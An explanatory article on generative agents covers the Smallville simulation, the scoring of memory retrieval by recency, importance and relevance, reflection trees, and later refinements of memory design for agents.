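# Generative Agents: Simulated Characters Driven by Language Models

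## What generative agents are and the town they were built for

Generative agents are simulated characters whose actions and speech come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model works from a stored record of what each character has experienced. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced these agents with Smallville, a two-dimensional game town of 25 characters. The town's best-known episode is a Valentine's Day party.

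The researchers gave one character, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. They did not script what followed. Isabella invited friends and customers as she ran into them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Her friend Maria Lopez agreed to help, and that night asked another character, Klaus Mueller, to come along. Five of the guests came to the cafe at the right time.

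The paper's abstract traces all this to a single suggestion from the user, though the researchers had also written into Maria's biography that she had a crush on Klaus. Even so, any step could have failed. Isabella might have told nobody, or a guest might have forgotten. In a conventional game, a developer would have had to script the behaviour of dozens of characters to get the same evening. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody scripted and that arises from the characters' dealings with one another. "We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023).

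In this field, an "agent" is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Park and colleagues freely describe their agents with verbs such as "invite", "remember" and "decide", but they note that this wording is shorthand. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour can be believable without implying any genuine agency.

### Language models, prompts and the limits of memory

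A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it with more text, called the completion. It has learned from an enormous body of writing what tends to follow what. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 only the instruction to write an original social media post, and one completion was a message from someone considering a career in web development. A longer prompt that describes who is writing and where produces a more specific completion. Much of the training text comes from the web, where people often comfort, advise and insult each other, so the model can produce plausible behavior for a kindly professor or a troll.

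By itself, a language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so whatever should influence a character's behaviour has to be in the prompt each time. The model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Smallville ran on gpt3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, and a character's full history did not fit into its window. Park and colleagues add that a full history can distract the model from what matters at the moment. A larger window could hold more of the history but would not necessarily prevent this distraction.

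The program therefore has to pick out the memories relevant to the present situation, and it can use embeddings to compare texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts on related subjects have similar lists. If two students are discussing a chemistry test, the embedding of their conversation will be more similar to that of a memory about the teacher than to that of a memory about breakfast.

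### Believability as a goal

Park and colleagues set out to make their agents' behaviour believable. Mateas (1999), a member of the Oz Project, a Carnegie Mellon University group that had spent a decade on interactive characters, explains the term in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*. It comes from the character arts, meaning animation, drama and fiction. A believable character seems lifelike, acts in ways that make sense and lets the audience suspend disbelief. It doesn't have to be clever, or even realistic, since Bugs Bunny is believable. Most research in artificial intelligence measures competence, for instance by counting the problems a program solves, but only the audience can judge whether a character is believable.

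The Oz group drew up a list of requirements for characters from the writings of animators and dramatists. Characters should have distinct personalities and emotions, pursue their own aims whether or not anyone is interacting with them, and change over time, as should their relationships. The group added abilities that human actors already have, such as memory, language, quick reactions and the ability to pursue several goals at once. Much of this list could serve as a specification for the agents in Smallville.

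The two projects differ on control, though. The Oz group wanted artists to shape a character at every level, from its motives to its walk. Mateas objected to emergence because an author who relies on it can only make informed guesses about the mechanism, run the system and see what happens. That fairly describes the Valentine's party, where the researchers could give Isabella the intention to host but could not set the guest list.

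Tests have also failed to support some of the traditional requirements. *Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026) cites an earlier user study in which self-motivated action did not make characters in a virtual world more believable. Cochinescu suspects that this result holds for scenes people watch from outside but may not hold in one-to-one conversation. The finding is relevant to Smallville because most people see the town from outside. He also distinguishes a character's internal mechanisms, such as memory and planning, from the cues that lead an observer to attribute a mind to it. He predicts that people will rate two agents with identical mechanisms differently if one has a flatter manner, but he has not yet run the experiment.

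Game developers have a practical interest in believable characters. *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) reports that players who rate a game's characters as believable also tend to enjoy the story more, feel more immersed and want to interact more. This is an association, and a good game may well raise all of these ratings.

Believability in this sense means how much a character's behaviour looks, to an observer, like that of a person with the same history. A simulated town could convince everyone who watched it and still be a poor guide to how a real town would behave.

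### What earlier methods could not do

Most characters in commercial games follow rules that a developer wrote beforehand. In a finite-state machine, the character is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as patrolling or fleeing, and rules determine when it switches. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the game checks repeatedly to choose the next action. Dialogue trees attach a prepared reply to each line the player can choose. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* that such scripting makes characters consistent but limits them to what a designer has authored. Rules gave characters in *The Sims* and *Mass Effect* a rudimentary social life. But 25 characters make 300 possible pairs, each with a changing history and any number of things to talk about, which is more than any writing team can script by hand.

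Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules with trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat professional players at *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* this way. The reward is easy to define in these games because each match has a winner. It is far less obvious how to score whether a character spends an ordinary day believably, and Park and colleagues note that learning methods had not produced believable characters for open worlds, where there is no opponent to defeat.

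Cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind in software, came closest in spirit to generative agents. The computer scientist Allen Newell pioneered this work, and Soar is the best-known example. Researchers used Soar to build Quakebot, an opponent in a first-person shooter, and TacAir-Soar, which supplied pilots for air-combat training. Such agents had a short-term and a long-term memory and repeatedly cycled through perceiving, planning and acting. Smallville's characters have the same outline, but their memories are stored and used differently. Soar's memories held formal symbols, and at each turn the program matched the situation against procedures that people had written in advance, so an agent could not produce a kind of behaviour nobody had provided for. A generative agent stores its memories as ordinary sentences, and the language model composes a response to them.

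Park told Stanford HAI that researchers had given up on believable humanlike agents about ten years earlier because the problem was too hard. Some also argued that existing methods, however cumbersome, were good enough for the games people played.

### Social Simulacra, a forerunner without memory

Several members of the team had already used a language model to populate a social space, a discussion forum with no map. Designers of online communities tend to see trouble only after many members have joined, when it already does damage. *Social Simulacra* addressed this problem with SimReddit, a tool that fills a planned forum with invented members before any real ones join. The designer supplies the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten personas, each with a name and a short phrase. GPT-3 extends these to a thousand personas and then writes posts and replies in their names. The designer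 can change a rule and run the simulation again. In one example, a persona described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters idiots. After the designer added the rule "be kind", the same persona merely disliked them and conceded that others might not.

To test how plausible the results were, Park and colleagues took 50 real forums that had opened after GPT-3's release and regenerated each using only its stated goal and rules. They then showed participants pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. Participants chose wrongly in 41% of pairs on average. Guessing would have produced 50%, so they could only just tell the difference. Sixteen designers also tried the tool on their own communities and found uses and abuses they had not thought of, including Russian trolls in a forum on international affairs. The tool can generate several versions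 of the same forum to show the designer a range of things that might happen, and the team did not offer the conversations as forecasts.

For each reply, GPT-3 received a one-line description of the persona, the rules and the thread so far. When a thread grew too long for the prompt, the program cut the earliest part. The personas carried no memories between threads, so one who had quarrelled with a neighbour in one thread would enter the next knowing nothing about it. This does little harm in a mock-up of a forum, but it would ruin a simulation of a town whose inhabitants meet every day. Most of what the team added in 2023 is there to give each character memories it can use.

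### Smallville and its inhabitants

Smallville has a café, a bar, a park, a school, a college dormitory, houses and shops. These contain smaller areas and objects, such as a kitchen with a stove inside a house. Objects have states, so a bed can be occupied and a refrigerator can be empty. Each inhabitant appears as a small figure with a speech bubble of emojis showing what it is doing. Clicking on the figure brings up a full description of the action, such as Isabella writing in her journal. The characters talk to each other in plain English.

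The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for each of the 25 agents. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks well of Sam Moore next door, discusses local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno, and knows of two neighbours he has never met. When the simulation begins, the program splits the biography at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory. John's behaviour can drift away from these initial memories as new ones accumulate. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Isabella's description in a more structured form. It lists her age (34), innate traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable), hours of sleep and current preoccupation, which on 14 February is the party.

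Users can watch the characters or talk to them in a role of their choosing. When a user claims to be a news reporter and asks who is running for office, John talks about Sam Moore's candidacy. A user who wants to give an order speaks as the character's "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the sentence as a directive. When the inner voice told John that he was going to run against Sam, he entered the race and told his wife and son. Users can also change the characters' surroundings by rewriting the state of an object in words. If the user changes Isabella's stove from "turned on" to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. A user can also enter the town as an existing inhabitant or as a stranger with no history there. The other characters will start conversations with the user's character and form opinions of it as they would of anyone else.

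### One cycle from perception to action

The same cycle drives every character. At each step of game time, the game server sends whatever the character can see, and the program records it as observations, which are short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". These go into the memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the character has observed, concluded and planned. The program then retrieves memories for the language model's prompt based on how recent, important and relevant they are. From time to time, it also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from the latest memories and stores these conclusions, called reflections, as new memories. The model plans the character's day in outline and then fills in the hours and minutes, and these plans are also stored in the stream. Using the current plan, the latest observations and the retrieved memories, the model produces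 a sentence that either continues the plan or reacts to something new. The server turns this sentence into movement across the map or a change in an object, and any character close enough to see it receives a new observation at the next step.

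## How an agent stores and retrieves memories

Each record in the memory stream, called a memory object, holds a sentence in plain English, the time it was created and the time it was last accessed. Most are observations, such as Isabella setting out the pastries or Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test over coffee. Plans and reflections have the same form, so one search covers all three.

The program records observations without first judging whether they are worth keeping. *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for a Stanford course (Park, 2024), shows a sample of Isabella's stream from one moment late on 13 February. It includes entries for Maria chatting with Klaus, an empty chair and Giorgio playing the piano. The entry about Giorgio appears three times with the same time stamp.

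Summarising an agent's whole record to fit it into a prompt produced bland answers. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella what she was passionate about these days, a summary of all her experiences led her to talk about collaborating on events and projects and keeping the café clean and organised. With retrieved memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. This is one example and not a measured comparison, but the difference makes sense because a summary has to compress everything before a question is asked, so it loses particular details and keeps what is typical. Retrieval leaves the records intact and selects among them once the question is known.

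### Recency, importance and relevance

Retrieval starts from a query, which is either a description of the character's current situation or a question somebody has asked. The program gives every memory in the stream three scores.

The recency score starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory. The score falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.79 after two. Each retrieval resets it to 1, so even an old memory scores high if the character keeps using it. As a memory goes unused, its falling score makes the program a little less likely to select it the next time.

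When the program creates a memory, it asks the language model to rate the memory's importance from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of a 1, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated "cleaning up the room" at 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" at 8. Because the model rates each memory at creation, a chance remark that turns out to matter a day later still enters the stream with a low score.

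Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory, *m*, and the embedding of the query, *q*:

relevance = (*m* · *q*) / (|*m*| × |*q*|)

The numerator multiplies the two embedding vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two texts whose embeddings point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

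These scores have different ranges. If the program simply added them, importance, which goes up to 10, would swamp the other two, which do not exceed 1. The program therefore applies min-max scaling to each score:

scaled value = (value − lowest value in the pool) / (highest value − lowest value)

The program scales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the memories under consideration becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The final score is a weighted sum of the scaled values. Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1, so no memory can score more than 3. The program then adds the top-ranked memories to the prompt until it runs out of room. If all the memories tie on one of the three scores, the scaling formula divides by zero. A later implementation, Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, gives every memory 0.5 in that case.

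### A worked example

Suppose someone asks Isabella what she is excited about, and her stream holds only three memories. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the raw score followed by the scaled one, and the totals come from unrounded values.

| Memory | Hours since last access | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decorations for the party | 2 | 0.990 → 0.91 | 6 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 2.75 |
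| The refrigerator is empty | 0 | 1.000 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Discussing the party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.74 → 0.64 | 1.64 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the decorations and the conversation with Maria, which is a sensible choice. The conversation is the most important of the three, but it scores zero for recency even though its raw recency is only 11% below the refrigerator's. At a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a memory takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to lose half its recency, so one day makes little difference to the raw score. Scaling stretches that small gap to the full range because it is the widest gap in the pool. As a result, a day without access lowers a memory's score here as much as losing six points of importance.

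Suppose the pool also contains a fourth memory, which the program last accessed 48 hours ago, with an importance of 3 and a similarity of 0.65. It scores only 0.56 and is left out of the prompt. But it now has the lowest recency, so the scaled recency of the conversation with Maria rises from 0 to 0.47 and its total rises from 1.64 to 2.11, even though neither the conversation nor the question has changed. A day without access now lowers a memory's total as much as a drop of about three points in importance, instead of six, and this change can reverse the order of two memories. Although the three weights are equal, the effect of a difference in any one score depends on the range of that score in the pool.

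### Retrieval failures in Smallville

When Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days, the characters sometimes failed to retrieve memories they had stored. Rajiv Patel, a painter, said "I haven't been following the election too closely", although he had heard that Sam Moore was running. A real neighbour might well give that answer, so an observer who could not read Rajiv's memory stream would have no reason to suspect a fault.

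Asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, Tom was not sure there was one, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella there, "if one is happening!" The program had retrieved his plan to talk to Isabella at the party but not his memory of hearing about the party. The formula scores each memory separately, so selecting one does not also retrieve the memories it depends on. The language model also contributed to the error, because its prompt included the plan, from which a person would have concluded that there was a party.

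Retrieving the right memories became harder as the streams grew. The prompt has room for only some of them, and near-duplicates such as the lines about Giorgio can take up several places. Park and colleagues also warn that the agents may be vulnerable to "memory hacking", in which a carefully steered conversation convinces a character that something happened when it did not. The formula does not prevent this, because none of its three scores measures whether a memory is true.

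### A retriever that learns

Park and colleagues suggested tuning the three functions as future work. Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, instead replaced the formula with a small neural network that learns which memories to select. They built a text-only village with eight characters, including a farmer, a doctor and a mayor. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, as in Smallville, so that any improvement could not be due to a stronger language model.

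The network selects memories using cross-attention. It converts the embedding of the character's current situation into a query vector and the embedding of each memory into a key vector. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and picks the five memories with the largest weights. Cosine similarity compares the embeddings directly, whereas the network first converts them using adjustable numbers. It can therefore learn that a certain kind of memory is relevant to a certain kind of situation even when the two texts are not very similar.

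Three simulated days produced 1,280 training examples. For each one, a language model read the character's situation and gave a mark from 1 to 10 to the network's choice of memories, *S*, and another to the formula's choice, *S′*. The training program then calculated a loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log(1 + (*S* − *S′*) / 10), or 0 if this is negative

If the network's memories scored 4 and the formula's scored 6, the loss is about 0.22. If the network's memories scored at least as high as the formula's, the loss is 0. Training therefore corrects the network when it does worse than the formula but doesn't reward it further for doing much better.

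In a test covering one simulated day and 435 retrievals, the network's memories scored an average of 5.94, against 5.05 for the formula's. A language model did the scoring in both training and testing, so part of this gain may reflect that model's biases. Hong and He therefore ran a second test without a language model as judge. They invited characters to events at set times and places over ten simulated days, and recorded which of those who had agreed to come did so. Average attendance over five trials was 32.6% with the network and 24.6% with the formula, and it was higher with the network in every trial.

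The attendance test is the better evidence because it measures what the characters did. About two thirds of the promised visits still did not happen, though some of those failures may have come from planning rather than memory. No human judged whether the characters with the trained retriever were more believable.

Another way to evaluate retrieval is to compare the results with a list of correct answers. Stanford University's *Creating Generative Agents*, a programming exercise from Park's course, asks students to write the three scoring functions and interview a character called Matthew Jacobs. To earn full marks for retrieval, 80% of the memories found for each question must match a prepared list. This test is easy to repeat and doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but someone has to decide in advance which memories a character should recall.

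### Changes to the formula

Two papers disagree on how widely the Smallville formula is used. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based agent memories still use it, and that almost all later work has refined or replaced one of its parts. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, describes search by similarity alone as the dominant method and puts systems that combine several factors in a second group. Both papers treat embeddings as central. However, much of the recent work is on assistants that write code or talk to one user over many sessions, so its results may not hold for characters in a town.

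One change is to multiply scores instead of adding them. In the worked example, the empty refrigerator earned a full point merely for being recent. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) uses this formula instead:

score = similarity × (1 + 0.3 × salience)

Salience is a number between 0 and 1 that blends importance, recency, past use and other signals, and it can raise a memory's score by at most 30%. Even with the highest salience, the refrigerator would score only 0.78, while the party decorations would score 0.82 with zero salience. The design seems right for questions with a definite answer. But the evaluation switched off importance, recency and past use to isolate a new forward-looking term, so its results do not show how well the full blend works.

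The same system also uses a different recency score, 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of days since the last change. This score falls to 0.5 after three days, when the Smallville score would still be 0.70. But it later declines more slowly, and after 99 days it is 0.1, whereas the Smallville score would be practically zero. The choice hardly matters over a two-day simulation. A character that runs for months would need something like this slower decline for recency to keep favoring old events over even older ones.

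Other systems adjust the weights or add new kinds of match. *Caching for the Future* (2026), inspired by how scrub jays remember hidden food, scores memories by what happened, where and when, and by their links to other memories. Keywords in the query shift the weights, so an urgent question about time gives more weight to "when". *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic with generative agents, matches memories by keywords, place and time as well as meaning. Its keyword score is the number of keywords the memory and query share, divided by the number in whichever has fewer. A memory tagged only "bridge" and "morning" would fully match a longer query that contains both words.

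Exact words matter especially for names. Hindsight's *Recall*, the documentation of a commercial memory system, recommends keyword search for proper names, although it gives "Alice's job" and "Alice works as a software engineer" as an example of phrases that embeddings match well. Keyword search could also be useful in Smallville, where many of the questions people asked were about a named neighbour.

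*MemX* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, avoids the scaling problem in the worked example. It adds up weighted scores for meaning, recency, frequency of use and importance before normalising the total, so normalising cannot change the order of two memories, whatever else is in the pool.

Designers also have to decide what counts as an access. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes software for coding agents that updated an item's last-used time whenever it automatically put the item into a prompt. Everything in the prompt then looked recently used, and a rule meant to discard the least recently used items could discard the oldest ones instead. *MemX* guards against a similar error by counting the searches that returned a memory and ignoring the times someone viewed it. Mem0's *Memory Decay* describes a commercial system that raises a memory's ranking slightly each time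 a search returns it and gradually lowers the ranking of unused memories, but never removes them from consideration.

That last precaution is needed because programs that delete memories by importance delete constraints first, according to work by Lin and colleagues cited in *Memory That Looks Forward*. If a low-ranked memory is kept, the program can still retrieve it when a relevant question comes up.

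### Links between memories and selective writing

A graph store keeps links between memories alongside their text. In Tom's case, the program could have followed a link from "discuss the election with Isabella at the party", which it found, to "Isabella told me about the party", which it missed. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys this approach. The links can also affect ranking. *Memory That Looks Forward* includes a score based on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. The score favours a memory if other well-connected memories link to it. However, a person or program has to create the links, and retrieval can still miss a memory if the link to it is missing.

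Smallville records everything and selects what to use later, but many newer systems decide what is worth keeping before they store it. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes how Mem0 does this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mem0 collects the user's requests, the agent's replies and some evidence of what happened, such as the names of changed files and the error messages from failed commands. A language model then turns this into concise entries, or writes none if it finds nothing useful. When a later task begins, Mem0 ranks the entries using embeddings, keywords and named entities.

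In another design, the model keeps its own notes. In one version in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), the model receives its current notes and the new conversation after every session and returns a list of edits. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, gives its coding agents two text files. The short one introduces each new agent to the codebase, and the comprehensive one is organized for keyword search. In both designs, the agents maintain their own memory, whereas in Smallville the surrounding program records everything and uses a fixed formula to select memories.

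Selective writing would keep the three lines about Giorgio out of the store, but it has the same weakness as Isabella's summary, since the model has to predict what will matter before anyone asks. A coding assistant can do this fairly well because its future tasks will resemble its past ones. Prediction is harder for a character who may be asked about anyone in town, so the wasteful record in Smallville has an advantage there.

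The Production Agent's *The Retrieval-First Memory Bet, Re-examined* discusses two papers, Mem-π and MINTEval, which both argue that agents working on long tasks should not look things up in a memory bank by default. The writer maintains a retrieval database and so has a stake in the question. *SEDM* (2025) still retrieves memories, but a trained gate then decides whether to show them to the agent. The gate learns from how well the agent performed with and without the memories, and takes into account how much they lengthen the prompt.

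*When to Forget* (2026) counts the successes and failures that follow each use of a memory. It treats the resulting ratio as an association, not proof that the memory helped, and recommends against discarding memories that have been used too few times to judge. These methods matter most where stored lessons can mislead an agent on a task. They are harder to apply to Smallville because a conversation between neighbours has no clear success or failure to count.

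### Whether long context windows make retrieval unnecessary

If a model's context window can hold a character's whole history, the program could put everything into the prompt and let the model select what is relevant. Tom's prompt would then have contained both memories of the party. *Measure Before You Manage* made a small comparison of this kind, using coding agents instead of characters. It adapted the Smallville formula by counting agent steps instead of game hours and by giving relevance six times, and importance four times, the weight of recency. It then compared the formula with other ways of keeping an agent's working memory within a tight limit, and with a version that kept everything.

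The experiment measured how often an agent repeated a tool call, such as opening a file it had already read. On the eight tasks that every version completed, agents with the full history never repeated a call. Agents using the formula averaged 0.75 repeated calls per task, compared with 1.125 for a simple rule that favoured the newest items and 0.25 for a method that compressed different types of item differently. None of the differences between the formula and the other limited methods was statistically significant. With one run per task, the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage, but it suggests that the formula is not clearly better than the alternatives outside the setting for which Park and colleagues designed it.

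However, the full history used more input, about 2.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) over the eight tasks, compared with 1.2 million for the formula. With the formula, the agents also needed 285 extra calls to the language model to rate importance, more than the 198 calls they made for the work itself.

Retrieving only some memories saves more input as a character's history grows. If a character adds one memory at each step and the program sends the model the whole history every time, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the program has sent about 500,000 memories, counting repeats. If it retrieved 30 memories at each step instead, it would have sent at most 30,000.

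A short simulation with few characters may now be simpler to run without retrieval, provided irrelevant memories don't distract the model, as Park and colleagues worried they might. For a town that runs for months, selecting memories still makes sense because rereading all of them, including every empty chair and piano recital, would take too much computation. A larger context window helps there too, because the program can give the model more of the top-ranked memories, so a small scoring error is less likely to leave out the one that matters.

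## How an agent draws conclusions from its memories

Even when retrieval finds the right memories, a character may have only a list of separate events. Park and colleagues illustrate this by asking Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, to choose one person he knows to spend an hour with. With only observations to work from, Klaus names Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because he interacts with him most often, even though the two only see each other in passing.

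Maria Lopez would be a better choice. Klaus spends hours on a research project, and Maria works hard on research in a different field. No single observation records this shared interest, so the language model has to draw one conclusion from Klaus's memories of his own work and another from his memories of Maria, then connect them. The reflection step does this, and with it Klaus chooses Maria.

### The reflection procedure

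The program adds up the importance scores of the latest events a character has perceived and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150. Nineteen events scored 8 would be enough, as would 76 events scored 2. A character therefore reflects more often when more is happening. Characters in Smallville reflected two or three times a day.

The program then gives the model the 100 most recent records in the memory stream and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them. Klaus's records included entries about a book on gentrification he was reading, a conversation with a librarian about his project, and an unoccupied desk at the library. The model generated questions such as what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

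The agent uses each question as a query in the retrieval formula, which searches the whole stream, including earlier reflections, so the evidence can be much older than the 100 records that prompted the question. This matters most in quiet periods. If recent memories average less than 1.5 in importance, more than 100 of them accumulate before the next reflection, and the earliest don't influence the questions.

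The next prompt has the heading "Statements about Klaus Mueller", followed by a numbered list of the retrieved memories. In the published example, statement 1 is that Klaus is writing a research paper, statement 2 that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, and statement 3 that he is talking with Ayesha Khan about exercising. The question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" follows the list. The prompt also shows the model how to end each insight with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, for which the model cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 but not the conversation about exercise.

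Finally, the program stores each insight in the memory stream as a reflection, with pointers to the memories the model cited.

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, describe nearly every part of the design as a form of summarising. They call the three questions an "extreme" summary of 100 records, and the insights a summary with citations. They ran no experiments, but their account makes clear how much reflection depends on the model's ability to condense text. It fits less well with the conclusion that Klaus and Maria share an interest, because a summary restates its sources and that conclusion goes beyond them.

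### Trees of reflections

Statement 2 in Klaus's list is itself an earlier reflection. His observations show him reading the book, and the model concluded that he enjoys it. Because reflections can cite other reflections, they build up into what Park and colleagues call a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions higher up. Put together from the paper's examples, one branch might look like this:

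- Klaus is highly dedicated to his research (reflection)
  - Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification (reflection)
    - Klaus is writing a research paper (observation)
    - Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification (reflection)
      - Klaus is reading a book on gentrification (observation)

A similar branch about Maria's work lets the model conclude that she and Klaus share an interest in research. The program stores this conclusion as a sentence in the memory stream and can retrieve it directly when somebody asks Klaus whom he would like to spend time with. The model then does not have to work it out from dozens of observations that happen to fit into one prompt.

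In one interview, an interviewer asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without access to her reflections, she said she did not know what he liked, although she had interacted with him many times. With access to them, she said he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books or special software. Evaluators found the characters' answers more believable overall when the program had access to reflections.

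Reflection does not always produce such a specific answer. In the paper's sample interview, Klaus suggested giving Ayesha something that reflected their shared interests, "like a book", although he knew her thesis was on Shakespeare's language. He also named Ayesha, not Maria, as the person he would like to spend time with, and said Wolfgang had helped him with his paper. The story of Klaus, Wolfgang and Maria is therefore best read as an illustration of how reflection works, since Klaus's relationships and answers can turn out differently.

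### What the pointers do and do not guarantee

A developer can use the pointers to trace a conclusion back to the observations it was based on. If one of those observations turned out to be false, perhaps because a user had talked the character into believing it, the developer could also use the pointers to find which conclusions depended on it. The Smallville program does not correct such conclusions itself.

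The system does not check whether a cited memory supports the conclusion. The model writes the insight and its citations in the same completion, so it can cite plausible statement numbers for a claim that those statements don't support. Asking the same model to check its work might not help much. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model evaluating its own output may rationalise an early error instead of correcting it, because it has no independent check on its premises.

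A relevant citation can also be too weak to support its conclusion. Reading a book on gentrification is good evidence that Klaus is studying the subject but poor evidence that he enjoys it, since students read many books they dislike. But once the program stores his enjoyment as a reflection, the model can cite it as evidence of his dedication. Like Tom's plan for the party, the reflection can enter a prompt without the observation behind it, and the prompt then doesn't show how weak the evidence was. As a rough illustration, if each level of a tree is sound nine times out of ten and depends on the one below, a conclusion three levels up is sound only about 73% of the time.

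The same observation can support a conclusion twice, once directly and once through an intermediate reflection, so a conclusion that cites four memories may rest on only two or three events.

A false conclusion may last because it changes what the character does. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails. It stops making the request, so it never gets the evidence that would prove it wrong. *Honest Lying* (2026) found such persistent false beliefs in agents built on Reflexion, a system that writes itself lessons after failed attempts. In a town, a character who concluded that a neighbour disliked him might avoid the neighbour and never find out otherwise. One remedy the survey lists is to require agents to cite specific evidence. Smallville's characters already had to do this in 2023,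 and it makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

### Needs, emotions and closeness

A character can conclude through reflection that it is dedicated to research, but reflection does not track whether the character is hungry or lonely. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) adds such states by giving each character five needs (fullness, fun, health, company and energy) scored from 0 to 10, one of seven emotions, and a closeness score from 0 to 30 for each relationship.

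After every activity, the model judges whether it satisfied a need, and if so the program raises that need by one point. Otherwise the need has a set chance of falling by one. When a need drops to 3 or below, the program describes it in words, such as "very hungry", and prompts the model to decide whether the character should change its plans. A character with three hours to wait until dinner might then have a snack. After a conversation, closeness rises by one point if the character enjoyed it and falls by one if not.

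To test these judgments, the team had three volunteers label 144 activities from one simulated day in the Lin family. The model agreed with the majority of the volunteers on 97% of judgments about fullness and 86% about energy. It did much worse on the other needs because it counted far too many activities as satisfying them.

| Need | Agreement with volunteers | Activities the model counted | Activities the volunteers counted |
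|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 69% | 34% | 4.9% |
| Fun | 66% | 44.4% | 10.4% |
| Company | 74% | 47.2% | 24.3% |

A program that never counted any activity would have agreed with the volunteers more often on all three needs, and on health about 95% of the time. Some of the model's errors arose because it counted John Lin's work at the pharmacy, handling other people's medication, as good for his own health. Each error moves a score by only one point, so it does less damage than a false reflection might. But the errors all go in the same direction, so John's health score rises with every customer and he will seldom notice that he is ill.

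The needs affected behaviour. Eight characters who began the day with a health score of zero spent, on average, 156% more time than usual looking after their health. The equivalent increase was 56% for energy, 35% for fullness and only 12% for company, while time spent on fun fell by 9%. Individual results varied widely. Rachel Greene, from a simulation of the television series *Friends*, spent 45% less time eating when she started the day extremely hungry. Each condition was simulated for only one day, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

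### How a character's self-description drifts

Reflections also influence the short description of each character that the Smallville program writes at regular intervals and uses in many other prompts. The program copies in the character's name, age and innate traits unchanged. For the rest, it retrieves memories about the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, and the model summarises them. The description can change as new memories build up.

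Isabella's interests changed within two days. Other characters suggested ideas for her party that did not suit her, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Klaus, whose subject was gentrification, told his interviewer he was interested in "the intersection of local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature", which sounds like a mixture of his neighbours' concerns. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions made the characters too cooperative. The design can amplify this because a polite expression of interest becomes a memory, which the program may later use to describe the character.

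Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, attribute such drift to keeping a character's identity in the same store as everything else, where recent trivia can crowd out core traits. Their design keeps beliefs, values and traits in a separate graph and adds the relevant ones to the prompt before each action. They compared it with the Smallville architecture in a simulated mayoral election between Alice, a conservative, and Bob, a progressive. By the fourth of seven hourly steps, candidates with the separate graph recalled their identities better than those without it, with all three language models tested. The test is modest because the program supplied the facts that these candidates had to recall. The researchers also wrote the graphs by hand and kept them fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether an identity that changes with experience would stay coherent.

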